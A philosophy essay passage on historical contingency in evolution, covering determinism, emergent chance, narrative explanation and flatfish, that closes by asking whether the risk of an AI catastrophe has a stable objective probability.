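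The argument is less damaging than it looks. A determinist can imagine a world that obeys our laws but whose past always differed slightly from ours, too little for any fossil to record but enough for the asteroid to miss the Earth. It is odd that the difference must extend through all of history, but this does not undermine a claim about dinosaurs. Indeterminism also does not automatically supply the alternatives that Beatty wants. If quantum chance hardly affects anything as large as an asteroid, as Wagenmakers suspected, then an asteroid one day from impact will hit the Earth in practically every replay from that day.

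### Does contingency need indeterminism?

Ereshefsky and Turner object that Beatty needlessly takes sides on a disputed question of metaphysics. Inhabitants of a deterministic world would not know all the events that led to an outcome and would still want to find out how it came about. Ereshefsky and Turner recommend staying neutral about determinism, and add that Gould himself denied that contingency was "the titration of determinism by randomness".

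Their point about ignorance explains why people would still ask historical questions, but the manuscript's claim was about whether history matters. The marble example addresses that claim more directly, because where the marble ends up depends on the side it starts on, and no chance enters at any stage. The claim is true only if "matters" already includes the unpredictability sense of contingency.

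Another argument for neutrality is that if contingency required indeterminism, no experiment with lizards or bacteria could establish it, and biologists who believe they are testing Gould's idea would be mistaken. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* revisits a 1959 paper in which Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended the possibility that human history is deterministic. Nagel thought that no empirical investigation could prove or refute determinism, because failing to find the conditions that determine an event does not show that there are none. Physicists have not settled the matter either, since quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations (Bradley 2017, *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*).

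Powell and Mariscal argue that radical contingency requires neither indeterminism nor chaos, because it concerns all the histories that the laws of nature permit. Determinism implies that the actual starting state leads to one of these histories, but it implies nothing about what happens in the others. In *Indeterminism or Instability, Does It Matter?*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes makes a related proposal about science in general. He suggests that the useful division may be between stable and unstable phenomena rather than deterministic and indeterministic ones.

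Conversely, an indeterministic process can have an inevitable result if every possible path leads to it. Bouterse draws histories of this kind, which divide and then come together again. He concludes that contingency is almost completely independent of determinism, since the question of whether we were bound to end up here is about whether the possible paths converge.

To make contingency independent of determinism, Powell and Mariscal give up the identical replay, which they agree is trivial under determinism. Their version also relies on the idea of "most" lawful histories, which is hard to define because, as Wong points out, infinitely many histories cannot simply be counted.

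### One large-scale state, many small ones

Even if determinism is true, replays from identical starting conditions can end differently, as long as "identical" need not mean that every molecule is arranged the same way. The molecules of an ancestral population and its environment could be arranged in an enormous number of ways that share the same large-scale state, and different arrangements may lead to different results.

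List and Pivato make this idea precise in *Emergent Chance* (2015). They define a system's history as its path through its possible states. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, the laws allow only one continuation of the history so far, and indeterministic otherwise.

Suppose a machine holds a number from 1 to 8. Every second it doubles the number and subtracts 9 if the result is more than 8. Its display shows only "low" for 1 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 8.

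| Starting number | Next three numbers | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | low, low, low, high |
| 2 | 4, 8, 7 | low, low, high, high |
| 3 | 6, 3, 6 | low, high, low, high |
| 4 | 8, 7, 5 | low, high, high, high |

The machine is deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. Every number has exactly one successor, so the histories of the numbers never branch, but the histories of the display do, because "low" can be followed by either "low" or "high".

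Two replays of evolution that begin with the same species in the same climate are like two runs of the machine that both begin with "low". A biologist would call the replays identical, but a physicist who could see the molecules would call them altered. Gould's inconsistent wordings may therefore describe one experiment at two levels of detail. This also offers an answer to Beatty's complaint that sensitivity to initial conditions leaves the small initial differences unexplained, since the replays differed from the outset in ways that the biologist's description leaves out.

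Branching shows that there are alternatives but doesn't give them probabilities. List and Pivato argue that the higher level can have objective probabilities as well. They start from a list of requirements by Jonathan Schaffer, who thinks determinism rules out any chance between 0 and 1. Schaffer requires that a chance guide the beliefs of anyone who knows it, that only possible events have a chance above zero, that exact copies of a set-up have the same chances, and that laws determine the chances. List and Pivato think higher-level probabilities can meet these requirements if we state all the requirements at the higher level.

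The usual objection is that such probabilities only measure ignorance. Anyone who knew that the machine held a 3 would be certain that the display was about to change to "high", so a probability of one half only reflects information the display doesn't show. Bradley reports that Schaffer classes these probabilities as "epistemic" and that David Lewis called them "counterfeit chances".

List and Pivato reply that we can separate chance from ignorance at each level. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start from any of its eight numbers. Someone who has not seen the display may believe to degree one half that it reads "low". This is ignorance, which a glance at the display would remove. Someone who has watched the display from the start and seen "low" twice has missed nothing it showed, yet two continuations are still possible, each with a probability of one half. Knowing the hidden number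 would help her, but that information does not belong to the display's level of description.

The machine also illustrates a limit to this reply. Each possible run of three readings comes from only one starting number, so a careful observer could work out the hidden number after three seconds and predict every later reading. Higher-level chances therefore last only if the small-scale state cannot be inferred from the large-scale record. That condition seems to hold for bacteria, whose molecules vastly outnumber any observations of them.

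It is harder to settle whether the higher-level probabilities count as chances. Bradley thinks that what is possible depends on which facts we hold fixed, and borrows an example from Lewis. A person can speak Finnish given her vocal cords, but cannot given that she has never learned it. In the same way, "high" is possible given the display but impossible given the number. Those who say that only the lowest level has real chances must then show that there is a lowest level and a language that describes it.

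Eagle (2019) argues in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* that the dispute about possibility has reached a stalemate, because each side has a meaning of "possible" that makes its own claim true. He suggests asking instead what is settled. When you enter a labyrinth at 11:00, it is unsettled whether you will reach the centre by noon. If you get there at 11:49, it is settled and the chance is 1. But if the past and the laws already determined your route, it seems to have been settled before you went in, so the chance could not have been between 0 and 1 even then. Eagle allows that defenders of deterministic chance have principled ways to resist this argument, but he thinks doing so may require larger concessions than resisting the earlier arguments did.

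The result also depends on how we relate coarse events to fine ones. Kinney (2021), in *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, shows that an influential version of the argument relies on one particular method, and he proposes another.

Beatty's original unpredictability sense does not depend on answering this question. It requires only that more than one outcome is possible given the ancestors, the environment and selection. Wong's definition also requires probabilities, and the watcher's probability of one half came from assuming that all the starting numbers were equally likely.

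### Probabilities from a roulette wheel

Sometimes almost any assumption about the starting states gives the same answer. The method of arbitrary functions is based on this idea. Bradley traces the method to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré in the 1890s, and the philosopher Michael Strevens has developed it most fully.

Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black, and no green zero. When released at speed *v*, it makes exactly *v* turns before it stops, and croupiers release it at speeds between 10 and 20. The speed determines the colour, and increasing it by 1/36 moves the result on by one pocket. The range of speeds therefore consists of 180 narrow red bands alternating with 180 black ones, starting with red.

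One croupier is equally likely to use any speed in the range, so red comes up exactly half the time. Another prefers fast spins. Her probability density, which measures how concentrated her spins are around each speed *v*, is (*v* − 10)/50, so it rises in a straight line from zero at speed 10 to its highest value at speed 20.

Since each black band lies just above a red one, the second croupier slightly favours black. A step of 1/36 raises her density by 1/1,800, and over a band 1/36 wide this gives black an extra probability of 1/64,800. Over 180 pairs of bands the advantage adds up to 1/360, so red comes up 49.86 per cent of the time and black 50.14 per cent. The two croupiers spin very differently, but nobody would notice the difference in how often each colour comes up without recording well over 100,000 spins.

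The result depends on red taking up the same share of every short stretch of starting speeds, and on the probability density hardly changing over such a stretch. The probability of red will then be close to that share, whatever the overall distribution. For example, if the probability of each black band is within 10 per cent of that of the red band below it, red must come up between 47.6 and 52.6 per cent of the time. The probability of red depends much more on the wheel than on the croupier. If the red pockets were twice as wide as the black ones, both croupiers would get red about two thirds of the time.

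The method fails if the bands are too wide. The next table has the same two croupiers, but their range of speeds is divided into fewer pairs of red and black bands.

| Pairs of bands | Red, all speeds equally likely | Red, fast spins preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

With a single red-black pair, the wheel behaves like the bowl with a ridge. Slow spins give red and fast ones give black, so the probability of red depends only on how fast the croupier tends to spin the wheel. The method also fails if the starting speeds cluster too tightly. A mechanical arm that always released the original wheel at the same speed, to within a thousandth of a unit, would nearly always produce the same colour.

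Bradley adds two cautions. First, in a deterministic world, any actual spin has one speed and one result, whatever the bands look like. Second, the stability depends on which outcomes we ask about. Red has nearly the same probability for both croupiers, but a spin of more than 15 turns has a probability of 50 per cent for the first croupier and 75 per cent for the other.

He also quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who asks how a distribution over many possible initial states can be objective if only one of them ever obtained. The roulette wheel partly answers this. We do not have to find the correct distribution, because nearly all the smooth ones give about the same probabilities. But a distribution concentrated entirely on the red bands is also mathematically possible, and determinism gives no reason to exclude it. The method therefore needs some fact about the world, such as the unsteadiness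 of human hands, to explain why real starting states are spread smoothly.

Some of the processes behind evolution plausibly resemble the wheel. Which rabbits a fox catches depends on many small accidents of timing, so the chances that biologists assign to genetic drift may not depend much on the exact distribution of those accidents. Chaos can also produce the necessary mixing. For example, in the chaotic version of the logistic map, the starting values that leave the population above half its maximum after ten years form 512 separate bands.

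It is much less clear that human-like intelligence behaves like red on a roulette wheel. For the comparison to hold, small differences in the Cambrian seas would have to lead to intelligence in about the same proportion in every part of the range of starting states. If its evolution depended instead on one or two large thresholds, such as whether chordates survived at all, the probability of intelligence would depend on how we weighted the starting states, and we have no survey of those.

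### When the list of possibilities changes

The wheel and the machine each have a fixed list of outcomes, red and black for the wheel and "low" and "high" for the machine. Some theorists of biology, including Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician who works on the foundations of biology, think that life has no such list. *How Future Depends on the Past and on Rare Events* presents historicity as change in the space of possibilities itself. Past events may affect which quantities are relevant to describing a living system, as well as their values.

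In *Historicity, Temporalities, and Causality*, Tahar (2024) contrasts evolution with physics. In Newtonian physics, we can describe a system's space of possibilities in advance, and even in quantum physics we can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Evolution produces new kinds of process, such as the liver's regulation of glucose, which exists only in species that have evolved a liver. Living things also get their identity from their ancestry, not from fixed criteria. Any particle with the right mass and charge is an electron, but a cat has to descend from cats, so nobody could have defined cats before their ancestors existed.

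This claim goes further than indeterminism. A radium atom may decay or not, and physicists can give a probability for each outcome. Mathematically, a probability is a number assigned to a set of possible histories. If no such set existed before livers evolved, their evolution had no probability beforehand, not even an unknown one.

Tahar finds both this view and its rival in Darwin. Darwin wrote that nobody could predict which groups of organisms would ultimately prevail, but he usually attributed such surprises to our ignorance of the causes. In an early draft, he imagined a being that could perceive differences invisible to humans and select among organisms with foresight over centuries. Tahar compares this being to Laplace's all-knowing intelligence.

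The best reply on behalf of the view that possibilities are fixed begins with determinism. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* argues that novelties can appear in a system that has only one possible course, citing convergent evolution. Flippers were new to the ancestors of ichthyosaurs and again to those of dolphins, yet similar causes produced them both times.

A similar reply applies to probability. The number of possible particle arrangements did not increase when livers evolved, since every liver is one of those arrangements. Likewise, if someone reprogrammed the machine's display to show "square" for 1 and 4, we could talk about a new kind of event, but the sequences of numbers would be the same. So if physical histories have probabilities, the set of histories that contain livers can have one too, even though the concept of a liver did not exist in the Cambrian. Longo's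 objection therefore does not apply to Gould's question about intelligence, since we already have the concept and are asking about the past.

The reply assumes that each biological possibility corresponds to some set of physical ones, which those who think that biology has its own changing quantities may deny. The reply also gives little help to forecasters. A forecaster who cannot list every outcome has to group the rest under "something else", and the method of arbitrary functions cannot give that group a probability because it requires knowing which starting states lead to which outcomes.

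## Do contingent outcomes call for narrative explanation?

Historians and palaeontologists usually explain a known outcome by telling a story about how it came about. Farrell (2024) recounts in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are* that the philosopher Carl Hempel thought such stories were only sketches of explanations. In a full explanation, called a covering-law explanation, the outcome follows from a general law and a starting condition, as when copper dissolves in acid. Beatty thinks a story, rather than a covering-law explanation, is the right kind of explanation for contingent outcomes.

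### One fish explained twice

Beatty illustrates this with flatfish such as halibut and sole, which lie on one side on the sea floor and have both eyes on the side that faces up. We can explain the position of the eyes roughly as Hempel wanted. Natural selection tends to give a species features that suit its way of life, and an eye facing the sand would be useless, so both eyes face up. This explanation doesn't mention the fish's ancestors.

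It also applies equally well to skates and rays, which lie on the sea floor too but are flattened from top to bottom, so it can't explain why flatfish have lopsided skulls. Nor does it explain how the change could have begun. In 1871 the zoologist St. George Mivart objected that selection would not have favoured the first steps, because a lower eye that had moved only slightly towards the top of the head would still have been in the sand. Darwin hardly used selection to explain those steps. He suggested that young fish strained to look upwards with the lower eye and that their offspring inherited the effect.

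In the story Beatty finds most promising, flatfish descend from upright fish with an eye on each side. Their descendants took to lying on their sides, and later began to prop themselves up on their fins to lunge at prey, as some living flatfish do. This lifted the lower eye out of the sand, so a slight shift of that eye now gave a slightly better view, and selection could move it over the top of the head in small steps. Biologists have not settled on this account, but it shows why the order of events matters. If the eye had started to move before the fish raised their heads, the move would have been useless or harmful.

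The story still depends on general truths, for example about selection and what an eye can see through sand. *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them* argues that this is true of all histories, because without lawlike connections between the events they would be mere lists. But we can't learn from the laws that the fish lay down or raised their heads.

### Turning points

In his 2016 article, Beatty uses the branching diagram in which A can lead to B1 or B2, and B1 to C1 or C2. Suppose that B2 would have led to C3 or C4 instead, and that history went from A to B1 to C2. B1 belongs in the story because A did not guarantee it, so readers have to be told that it happened, and because C2 could not have happened after B2, so the outcome depended on B1. Beatty calls such an event a turning point.

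A storyteller can leave out an event that lacks either feature. If B1 always follows A, readers who know about A can infer B1. If B1 and B2 lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, mentioning B1 doesn't help explain the ending. For example, there would be little point in describing a marble's whole journey to the bottom of a smooth bowl. Beatty and Carrera wrote in 2011, in a passage Farrell quotes, that a narrative suits the critical points along the way and "would be superfluous without them."

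Each turning point also changes what can happen next. In *Narrating Chance*, Beatty describes a process that eliminates some possibilities and changes which ones can arise later, and he thinks natural selection uses chance in a similar way. Once the fish lay flat, raising the head could evolve, which in turn made it possible for the eye to move.

As Ereshefsky and Turner report, Beatty objected that Gould's passage on historical explanation, in which an event E arises because D, C, B and A came before it, covers only causal dependence. It leaves out that D might not have happened, even though chance survival was central to Gould's thought experiment in the same book. *On the nature of evolutionary explanations* still quotes the passage as the classic definition of a historical narrative, although by that definition even the dissolving copper has a historical explanation.

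Ereshefsky and Turner pointed out that Beatty's extra condition does not exclude the copper either, because nobody had to put it in the acid. He can reply that the copper has a story too, but a very short one with a single turning point. The copper and the flatfish then differ in degree, which seems right.

### Endings that anyone could have predicted

Ereshefsky and Turner also object that historians tell stories about outcomes that were very likely. They cite processes that Sterelny calls robust, including Peter Turchin's theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability. The process has many stages, and its result is predictable.

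Beatty could answer that such cases don't need a story. Farrell uses a test from Roth's *Essentially narrative explanations* (2017), by which an explanation is essentially narrative only if no other form would do as well. We can tell a story about how petrol enters a car's tank and ends up moving the car, but the workings of the engine explain why the car moves. If Turchin is right, a general account of empires likewise explains why a particular empire became unstable, and the details add only how it happened there. Sterelny himself contrasts robust processes with "actual-sequence" explanations, which trace a particular chain of events and are much closer to what Beatty has in mind.

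Farrell has a better example of a nearly certain outcome that still needs a narrative explanation. A cat starts to push a vase off a table just as someone bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes it. The vase would have fallen even without one of these, so its fall is robust. But no general process brings cats, clumsy people and earthquakes together, so we can only explain the fall by describing the separate histories that led to each of them acting on the table at that moment.

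Beatty's conditions can also cover likely outcomes if we read "unpredictable" as Turner's "causal insufficiency", because a turning point that nearly always goes the same way still counts as a turning point.

The remaining disagreement is about ignorance. Ereshefsky and Turner think people need narratives because of ignorance, whether or not determinism is true. Beatty partly agrees, writing that we need a narrative when "we don't otherwise know what will happen next". His best reply is that a reader who knew the laws and the starting state would still have to be told which branch history took, but only if the world were indeterministic.

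That difference is real, but historians can't detect it, so it can't help them decide when to tell a story. A more usable version of Beatty's view applies at the biologist's level of description. Like someone watching the display of List and Pivato's machine, a biologist who knows about the ancestors, the environment and selection may still need to be told what happened next, even if the molecules are deterministic.

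### Who or what the story is about

Ereshefsky and Turner's own account of historical explanation starts with a story that they think fails to explain. Ada runs for a train and catches it. Her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries, so he gets off and puts some apples in his basket. Cecilia, also shopping for fruit, sees him and buys some too. The story meets Beatty's conditions, because every step might have gone differently and every later step depended on an earlier one, but it seems to be just one thing after another.

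They think it lacks continuity, an idea they take from earlier philosophers of history. W. B. Gallie wrote in 1955 that historical explanations typically show either a continuous direction of development or something that persists through the events. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1975 that a historical narrative needs a central subject, a particular thing that lasts through the story and holds its parts together. The subject may be a person, a society, a species or a trait passed down a line of descendants.

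The Hawaiian islands are one of their examples. The Pacific plate is moving north-west over a hot spot that produces volcanoes. Kauai, in the west, formed about five million years ago, Oahu about three million, and the island of Hawaii, in the east, about 400,000 years ago. The islands are in a line because the plate kept moving while the hot spot stayed nearly still, and the easternmost is the largest because it has had the least time to erode. The central subject is the island chain, and the story traces how it grew.

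The explanation of a line of volcanoes formed by a hot spot is clearly historical, but it has hardly any turning points. Given the hot spot and the movement of the plate, a geologist could have predicted the line. An explanation can therefore be historical without explaining anything contingent, as Ereshefsky and Turner maintain. Beatty, however, asked when an outcome can't be explained without telling the reader what happened along the way, and this example doesn't undermine his answer.

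The requirement of a central subject is less useful for explaining what is wrong with the story about the apples. On Farrell's causal reading, each event must either involve the central subject or affect an event that does. If Cecilia is the subject, the story meets the requirement, since Ada's dash for the train led indirectly to Cecilia's purchase. But the story seems to lack evidence that Ada made much difference. Cecilia was already shopping for fruit and might well have bought apples without seeing Benson.

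Ereshefsky and Turner can also appeal to Gallie's account of how a historian "thickens" a story by adding steps and "tightens" it by showing how later steps depended on earlier ones. For example, the claim that insects' two pairs of wings evolved from the gills of ancient crustaceans is a weak explanation. A stronger one adds that a series of regulatory genes appeared in a particular order and removed appendages from one part of the body after another, until only the two pairs were left. But Beatty also draws on Gallie, who wrote that stories are dominated by a sense that events could turn out in different ways. Gallie's view seems to have included both continuity and turning points.

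Swaim's *What Is Narrative Possibility?* (2021) combines the two by treating possibility as a relation between a central subject and its environment. For the flatfish, this presumably means asking what a fish with that body could have become on that sea floor, more than whether some other course of events was possible in the abstract. Swaim presents this "ecological" approach as an alternative to both metaphysical and epistemological accounts of what might have happened.

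### Known only afterwards?

The other part of Ereshefsky and Turner's account concerns hindsight. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that to see the significance of an event as it happens, one would have to know which later events historians will connect it with. Ereshefsky and Turner point out that nobody in 1914 could intelligibly have said that World War I had just begun. Nor can anyone intelligibly say that a new species has begun at the moment it does, as Ereshefsky's example of polyploid plants illustrates.

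Narrating an event is a separate matter from predicting it. Someone in 1910 might have correctly forecast a European war without being able to describe it as the first of two world wars. Hindsight also doesn't show that the outcome was coming all along. Ereshefsky and Turner say that a good story gives a sense of getting closer to its ending, but storytellers know the ending and choose the events accordingly.

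People also tell stories about turning points before they know how things will end. In *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency*, de Cock (2026) studies the stories that decision-makers construct when they think they have reached a turning point. These stories link past experience to several possible futures so that people can compare those futures. De Cock's case study is the early development of molecular genetics in Germany from 1958 to 1960.

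De Cock thinks these stories can serve as evidence of contingency if a historian also does three things. The historian must show that, at the time of the decision, the usual constraints had loosened and the decision-makers were uncertain about the future. The historian must also show that something, such as the cost of changing an experimental set-up, then made the chosen path hard to leave. Finally, the historian must specify the scale of the claim, since a decision may redirect one institute without affecting the whole discipline.

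Fish leave no record of the options they had, but a committee may, and that record is better evidence about a path not taken than biologists can usually get. However, it shows only which options the members *believed* were open. They may have discussed a plan that no government would have paid for, or overlooked one that would have succeeded.

### What a story can say about the odds

Farrell links narrative to probability more directly. She thinks we need a narrative when the relationship between the first relevant cause and the outcome is unstable, meaning it holds under only a few background conditions. Her example is the evolution of human thought. Our mental abilities trace back to an ancestor we share with chimpanzees and bonobos, but theirs do too, so describing that ancestor explains very little about ours.

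The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy supplies the intermediate steps. In her account, a change in the environment led our ancestors to share the care of their young. Children could then take longer to develop, which allowed larger brains, and selection shaped those brains for cooperation and language. Farrell thinks each added event should raise the probability of the outcome, given the events told so far. This would explain why more detailed stories are better and why a good story seems to approach its ending. His account works whether or not determinism is true.

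The probability need not rise at every step, though, as Farrell allows. In the example of two routes to O1, the outcome starts with a probability of 0.132. On the second route, the probability falls to 0.10 after A2 and then rises to 0.20 after B2. A2 belongs in the story because it led to B2, even though it made the outcome less likely.

Farrell would judge a story by how much its events raise the probability of the outcome, by the evidence that those events occurred, and by the evidence that they caused one another. A story can have one of the last two kinds of evidence without the other. Some living flatfish raise their heads, which supports the claim that this would help a fish with a slightly shifted eye, but does not show that the ancestors of flatfish raised their heads before their eyes began to move.

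Even excellent evidence that every event in a story happened would not show how probable those events were. Suppose flatfish eyes can evolve only if a lineage first lies flat and then raises its head. The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for the three steps. The first set is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the second is 0.9 for each step.

| Story so far | Probability of flatfish eyes, first set | Probability of flatfish eyes, second set |
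|---|---|---|
| Upright ancestor | 0.018 | 0.729 |
| The fish lie on their sides | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| They raise their heads | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both sets fit the same story, with the same turning points in the same order. We would learn from the story that flatfish eyes depended on head-raising, but not whether head-raising was likely.

Counting turning points does not help either. Beatty and Carrera wrote that the more forks there are on the way to an outcome, the more points there are at which history matters. But an outcome that needs ten events, each with a probability of 0.99, still has a 90 per cent chance, while an outcome that needs one fair coin to land heads has a 50 per cent chance. Storytellers also leave out many forks. Turner and AboHamad (2023), in *Narrative Explanation and Non-Epistemic Value*, find that values other than the pursuit of knowledge typically play a role in both Beatty's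 account and Ereshefsky and Turner's. We tell the story of *Pikaia* more often than those of other Burgess animals partly because we care about our own ancestry.

The existence of flatfish does little to favour the second set of probabilities, even though that set makes the outcome about 40 times more probable, because we picked this lineage for having become flat. If 300 independent lineages had the opportunity, the chance that at least one of them would become flatfish is over 99 per cent even on the first set. The outcome would favour the second set if we had picked one lineage of upright fish at random and then found that it had become flat.

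The two sets do differ in how many of the 300 we should expect to become flatfish, about 5 on the first and about 219 on the second. We can't get that number from a story about a single lineage, so we have to look at other lineages. Groupers hunt on the sea floor without lying flat, and some triggerfish and wrasses rest on their sides but have kept an eye on each side. These cases suggest that the steps are far from certain, although shared ancestry and occupied niches make them hard to count properly, as they do for cases of convergence.

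## Would contingency leave an AI catastrophe without a stable objective probability?

Biologists can get some idea of how likely flatfish were to evolve by looking at other fish that hunt on the sea floor. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence would happen once or not at all, and we have no second civilisation to compare with ours. People still estimate its probability, usually as p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause something like human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

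Neither of Beatty's senses of contingency by itself removes the objective probability of an AI catastrophe. If history could go either way from this point, or if it depends on a few decisions that nobody has made yet, it may be hard to see what would fix an objective number, and subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, may seem to be all we can have. But an objective probability comes into doubt only when the catastrophe depends heavily on an earlier event that has no objective probability of its own. This is an inference from Beatty's work, since writers on AI risk do not seem to use his distinction.

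### Three things "stable" could mean

People who doubt that an AI catastrophe has a stable probability may mean that the number changes over time, or that it changes when reasonable people describe the outcome or weight the possible starting conditions differently. Or they may mean that it matches no frequency, such as the share of replays of history in which the catastrophe happens.

Few chances stay constant over time. A gene variant's chance of taking over a population by drift, for example, changes with its share of the population until it reaches 0 or 1, and the population's make-up determines that chance at every stage. The chance of an event by a given date changes even when the yearly risk is constant. If AI carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, to use an invented figure, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years would be about 18 per cent. After ten safe years,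 the chance of one by the same date would be about 10 per cent, even though the yearly risk had not changed.

Whether a probability stays the same when assumptions change depends on what determines it. If the complete state of the world leaves several futures open, that state determines the chance, and there are no starting conditions to weight. If determinism is true, any chance between 0 and 1 has to come from a coarser description, and it may depend on how we weight the starting conditions. Nearly all reasonable weightings give about the same probabilities for the roulette wheel, but nobody has shown that this holds for the history of AI.

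If a catastrophe is contingent only in the unpredictability sense, we could estimate its chance by replaying events from the same state. With a chance of 0.16, it would happen in about 16 of 100 replays, and usually in 9 to 23. In the bowl with a ridge, which illustrates causal dependence, replays that start on the same side always end the same way, so the frequency of an outcome is 0 or 1. Varying the starting side can give other frequencies, but they reflect how often the experimenter chose the left side.

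Engineers can replay an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, though nobody can replay a civilisation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes how to save an agent's environment and running processes partway through a task, then restart from that point. If the random numbers are the same and the rule for choosing actions is fixed, every restart should be identical bit for bit. Experimenters can estimate how often the agent fails by restarting it many times with fresh random numbers. They can also change the history the agent sees, for example by inserting an error that never occurred, while leaving the environment as it was. In Beatty's terms, the restarts with fresh random numbers test unpredictability and the inserted errors test causal dependence.

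These experiments can measure how often a particular agent fails in a particular way. A catastrophe would also involve the people who use the agent, the companies that compete to sell it and the governments that might step in, and nobody can save and restart those.

### When the outcome hangs on one event

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.30 if event A happens and 0.02 if it does not. A might be one company's decision to release a model before testing it properly. The overall probability of a catastrophe then depends on how probable A is.

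| Probability of A | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.272 |
| A has none | none, only limits of 0.02 and 0.30 |

If A has a probability of 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.16 until the company decides, and then it rises to 0.30 or falls to 0.02. The two later values average 0.16, so the change doesn't show that the earlier value was a mistake. The chance of a catastrophe has the same standing as the chance that a gene version will take over, which also changes as events unfold.

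If A has no objective probability, we have no weights for the average. The total probability must still lie between 0.02 and 0.30, but no fact about the world determines where in that range it falls. Someone who still says 0.16 is using a probability for A that comes from her own beliefs.

The limits differ by 0.28, which is how much difference A makes to the chance of a catastrophe. Desjardins compares the same two conditional probabilities to decide whether an outcome is path dependent. If the figures were 0.30 with A and 0.27 without it, A's missing probability would hardly matter. If a catastrophe were certain with A and impossible without it, the limits would be 0 and 1, and we would know nothing about its probability. So the more strongly a catastrophe depends on an event without a probability, the less precisely its own objective probability is fixed.

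The limits are only as reliable as the conditional probabilities. Suppose that, after A, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.55 if a further event B occurs and 0.05 if it doesn't, and that B also lacks a probability. The upper limit then rises from 0.30 to 0.55. A long chain of such events could push the limits close to 0 and 1.

### Unknown or non-existent?

The best-known objection to these numbers is that too little evidence supports them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters lack a good way to justify them to a sceptic. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology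 and government. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 per cent.

Track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event, and a rival who does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent. They calculate that a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

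This thought experiment assumes that every event has a true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. Their argument therefore gives good reason to think that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it leaves open whether such a chance exists. On the propensity view, even a coin tossed once and then melted down had some definite bias, though nobody can now measure it.

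They conclude that policies restricting AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which goes further than this ignorance allows. A reader commented that someone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident that restrictions are likely to increase it.

### One risk, several numbers

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In one, he suggests a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he puts the existential threat at more than 50 per cent, apparently with no deadline.

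*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a civilisation-scale catastrophe from a permanent loss of humanity's future. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, or lose control of its future gradually without one. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.20, that a quarter of catastrophes end in permanent loss, and that gradual loss without any catastrophe has a probability of 0.03. The probability of permanent loss is then 0.05 through catastrophe and 0.08 by any route. "The probability of an AI catastrophe" could mean 0.20, 0.05 or 0.08, and all three could be objective.

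The modal range, the set of histories under consideration, is harder to agree on. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that we can ask how likely an asteroid is to destroy us if nobody tries to stop it, but we can't ask the same about AI, which wouldn't exist without human activity. There is also no clear line between building AI and making it safe, because a product that does what its owner wants is both safer and easier to sell. We can still ask about all the histories that might follow from today, including those in which people respond to the danger. A survey that doesn't specify how people respond may collect answers about different ranges.

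Surveys of AI existential risk give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, while the audience's mean was 50.5 per cent before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. The organisers had also added a phrase about "unimpeded" development to the question, which may have led some people to focus on histories in which nobody intervenes.

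How we average over uncertain steps can change the answer as much as the wording does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into four component probabilities and calls putting numbers on them daunting. Suppose there are only two steps, each with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.01, and we have no idea which. The average for each step is 0.455, and multiplying the averages gives an overall probability of about 0.21. But the overall probability is 0.81 in one of the four possible combinations and below 0.01 in the other three.

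Bates uses reasoning of this kind in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to argue that the real risk is probably below 3 per cent. His best estimate is about 1.6 per cent, compared with the 7 to 35 per cent that the organisers of the essay contest he entered had in mind. In the two-step example, a person who has to bet on a catastrophe should use 0.21, even though the objective chance is probably below 0.01. These figures are consistent because 0.21 is a degree of belief that averages over several possible chances.

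### Events that may have no probability

An unprecedented event can still have a probability. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction was unprecedented, and so, almost certainly, is the order of the cards in any well-shuffled pack. Unprecedented events lack a record of similar cases. If objective probabilities are frequencies in such records, an unprecedented event has none, but if they are propensities, it may have one that nobody can measure.

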